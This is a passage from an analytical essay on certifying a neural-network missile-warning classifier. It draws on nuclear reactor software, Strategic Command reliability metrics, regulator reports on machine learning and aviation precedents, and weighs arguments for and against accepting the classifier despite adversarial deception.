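The assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the software was reliable enough. Other experts wanted a long series of tests that matched the emergencies expected in service, which would have supported the same reliability figure with more confidence. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for deciding whether this extra confidence was necessary. The inspectorate had to use its judgement, even though the system was far easier to analyse than the launch classifier.

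The protection software had several advantages that a launch classifier lacks. It mostly compared readings such as temperature with fixed limits, and the channels voted on whether to shut the reactor down. Welbourne estimates that about 80 ordinary logic diagrams can represent this kind of protection. The possible emergencies and their frequencies were well understood, so testers knew what a representative sample looked like. Shutting down by mistake was a lesser safety problem than failing to shut down, so designers could err towards shutting down.

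The Sizewell case also had little to do with an opponent. Littlewood and colleagues treat the "cyber threat" as an emerging concern that operators should prepare for. They also advise against using neural networks in systems that need high integrity, because the networks can behave unpredictably and their recommendations are hard to validate. Networks and testing methods have improved greatly since 1998, but the advice shows that people who studied this precedent were unwilling to extend it to neural networks in such systems.

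Canada's Darlington station used software for both of its protection systems, with different computers and programming methods. Welbourne understands that its designers claimed one failure in 10,000 for each. After the regulator demanded more evidence, the project demonstrated about 10,000 successful shutdowns from randomly generated emergencies. By the 3/*n* rule, those tests support a claim no better than about three failures in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, so the designers' claim must have relied on other evidence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the software could not be changed after commissioning because it was not feasible to show that changes were harmless. A classifier that needs retraining whenever somebody discovers a new attack could face the same problem.

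### The measured reliability of command procedures

Strategic Command's instruction SI 526-01, from June 2020, applies similar methods to people and communications. In his March 2026 analysis, Hayes describes how the command estimates the reliability of "command and control procedures", meaning the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to commit a weapon in time. The measurement runs from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, and includes decoding the order, authenticating it and unlocking the weapon.

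The military services gather the evidence in tests and exercises. Each service chooses its own statistical method, such as a moving average or a cumulative total, and Strategic Command must approve it. The command also grades the radio links between its airborne command posts and the missile launch facilities on their performance over the previous 12 months. A link that connects 99 percent of the time is rated green, and one below 96 percent is rated red. The actual reliability figures are classified.

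Strategic Command uses the procedures figure to find weaknesses and trends, but leaves it out when calculating the chance that a weapon will reach its target. Hayes considers this a serious gap. In his example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, so the chance of both is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent. A planner who used only the missile's figure would overestimate that chance as 90 percent.

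Including the procedures figure might not help much in a war. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense. Carter argued that connections would fail and recover from minute to minute during a nuclear attack, as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. The chance of a message getting through would depend on so many assumptions that a single probability would be almost meaningless. Hayes concludes that the grades may give commanders an illusion of control.

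This precedent is close to missile warning because it involves crews, messages and deadlines, but it offers little support for the classifier. The grades help identify faults, since a link that drops from 99 to 95 percent in peacetime probably needs repair. They provide no evidence of how the link would perform against someone trying to cut it. The classifier's results from routine exercises would have the same limitation.

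### What civil regulators say about machine learning

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the successor to the inspectorate that approved Sizewell's software, has examined two proposed uses of machine learning with the companies that want them. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with the regulator's existing rules. This is not a formal regulatory position, and approval would depend on the detailed design.

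Neither proposal requires a highly reliable model. In one, a model sorts X-ray images of welds, and a specialist reviews every image it flags but only occasionally checks the ones it clears. The target is to detect 90 percent of the defects that need action, with 95 percent confidence. The other proposal is for handling radioactive waste. One of its models currently finds about 80 percent of the items it is meant to pick out, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. These failure rates are 100 or more times higher than the one the inspectorate accepted at Sizewell. The weld model also shares a weakness with the launch classifier, because a person may never see a defect that it wrongly clears.

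In research that ONR commissioned and summarizes, the consultancy Adelard found that researchers do not yet have suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. Adelard also found that AI can succeed in many nuclear applications when combined with other technology, and ONR sees signs that a suitable overall design may make some of these systems demonstrably safe. These findings could be used to argue for or against a warning model.

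The Sizewell approach doesn't transfer easily to machine learning. British regulators expect the case for a computer-based safety system to include both evidence that its developers did excellent work at every stage and an independent examination of the result. In the study that ONR published, Adelard finds that machine learning weakens both. Good practice is still changing quickly, and even developers who follow it cannot trace their intentions through to the model's behaviour. Independent examiners mostly have to treat the trained model as a black box. They also cannot assume that a model that handles two similar inputs correctly will handle an input between them correctly, since its output may change abruptly.

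Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with uses that can barely affect safety. Models whose errors conventional equipment can catch would come next, such as one that can shut something down but has a conventional system as backup. Safety-critical uses would come last, if at all, because Adelard thinks AI may not be feasible for some of them. Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of this work.

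Adelard generally ranks advisory systems as low risk, but makes an exception for those that could mislead operators making critical decisions. Its highest category of risk by consequence is for models that can significantly affect safety functions and whose errors are hard to detect. A launch classifier that misses a disguised missile belongs in this category.

Other countries are at a similar stage. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise in which regulators and industry experts developed a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors nuclear power plants in real time. A mock case is useful practice, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the evidence is good enough to run a real plant.

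Aviation offers a precedent for a much bolder claim. Littlewood and colleagues describe how the US aircraft industry aims for no more than one design failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for anyone to confirm by testing. Regulators accept an aircraft based on sound engineering principles and a disciplined development process. Engineers calculate the failure rate later from the experience of a large fleet, in which thousands of aircraft meet ordinary weather and faults every day. A warning model would lack that later check, because an opponent can leave it alone for 20 years and then attack it once.

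### The argument that a bounded case could pass

Supporters of the classifier can point out that nuclear surety requires officials to judge that measures are adequate, not to prove it. When the United States stopped explosive testing, it lost its most direct source of evidence about its warheads. The laboratories replaced it with several weaker kinds of evidence, criticized one another's work, and had their directors sign the resulting assessments every year. Officials have relied on those assessments for three decades.

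The Sizewell inspectors did not require perfect software either. They worked out how reliable the plant needed it to be, limited how much reliability could be claimed for it, and had a simpler system alongside it. The classifier's developers could claim even less for it. If the classifier can only add marks, and crews detect launches as well when it is wrong as they did before they had it, the developers can make their case without a reliability figure for the network. Testing its resistance to attack would still be worthwhile, but the case would hold even if the results were misleading.

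These precedents don't involve an opponent, but that matters less than it seems to, because nuclear weapons surety has dealt with opponents in other ways. Spies and saboteurs have threatened nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the United States protects them with measures such as codes, locks, background checks and rules against working alone. Officials use their judgement to accept these measures as a whole, and they could accept a set of measures for a warning model in the same way.

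Supporters can add that rejecting the classifier also carries risks. Nobody has proved that the older software and an unaided crew can withstand deception. If every new component must meet a standard that the existing ones never met, the warning system will keep its present weaknesses indefinitely, and it may miss faint launches that only the classifier would have noticed.

### The argument that an opponent removes the ground for extrapolation

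A sceptic can accept these precedents and still argue that they don't apply to the classifier. In each sound precedent, people had reason to believe that untested cases would resemble tested ones. Warhead designers had the results of more than 1,000 explosive tests and a physical theory that linked them. Sizewell's assessors could read the program and knew which emergencies to expect. The classifier's developers have no theory of what their network has learned and no list of the deceptions an opponent will stage.

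Applying the warhead calculation to the classifier shows the problem. Suppose the classifier gives a real launch a score of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.60, so the margin is 0.35. If weather and detector noise change the score by at most 0.05, *M*/*U* is 7, much better than the warhead's 2. But if the uncertainty is 0.82, the drop that many tiny calculated changes caused in the earlier example, the ratio is about 0.43, and a drop that large makes the classifier miss the launch. Nobody can calculate how far the scenes an opponent could stage would move the score, so the ratio is reassuring only if the developers assume that nobody is choosing the disturbance.

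Layers do not necessarily solve this, because an opponent would look for a weakness that they share. Sizewell's wired system was valuable because software faults are accidental and not aimed at weaknesses in the wiring.

Surety's experience with saboteurs also does not transfer completely. A guard can inspect a lock, a mathematician can calculate the odds of guessing a code, and two workers in a room can each see what the other is doing. People accept these measures partly because they understand how each one could fail. Nobody has that understanding of the network's own resistance to manipulation, if it were included among the measures.

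Finally, a sceptic could object that official acceptance does not make an argument sound. If Hayes is right, officials accepted Strategic Command's figures for its procedures even though they could learn little from them in a war. Nobody knows how many other approvals were mistaken, because a crisis may not yet have exposed the errors.

### The premises behind each argument

| Premise | Which argument needs it | What evidence exists |
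|---|---|---|
| Crews do as well with a wrong or silent classifier as they did before they had it. | Acceptance | Exercises can test this directly, but habits may change over the years. |
| No single plan can defeat both the classifier and the measures behind it. | Acceptance | Testers can look for shared causes, but cannot show that they have found them all. |
| The threat model includes the attacks that an opponent would find easiest. | Acceptance | This depends on intelligence, most of which is secret. |
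| The case relies on the network's own resistance to attack. | Scepticism | The developers decide this when they choose what the classifier may do. |
| An opponent can turn a weakness in the network into a scene it can stage. | Scepticism | Physical attacks have fooled other infrared models, but open sources contain no trial on missile warning. |
| Neither a margin nor a proof covers the scenes an opponent would stage. | Scepticism | This is true today, because nobody has specified in brightness values what a launch looks like. |

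The two arguments conflict most directly over whether the case relies on the network's own resistance to manipulation. If the classifier can dismiss a warning or count as one of the two required confirmations, the case depends on predicting how the network will respond to untested scenes, and the sceptic's objection applies in full. None of the precedents supports such a prediction when an opponent is trying to manipulate the system. Sizewell, the closest precedent, had readable software and known emergencies, and still received only modest credit.

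If the classifier can only add marks, the sceptic has to argue instead that the crews, screens and radars in the rest of the warning chain will fail when the marks are wrong. Exercises with false marks can test that claim.

A good result would still be temporary, because a crew that trusts the marks may get out of practice, whereas trusting a warhead does not make it less reliable. The exercises would therefore have to continue for as long as the classifier stayed in service.
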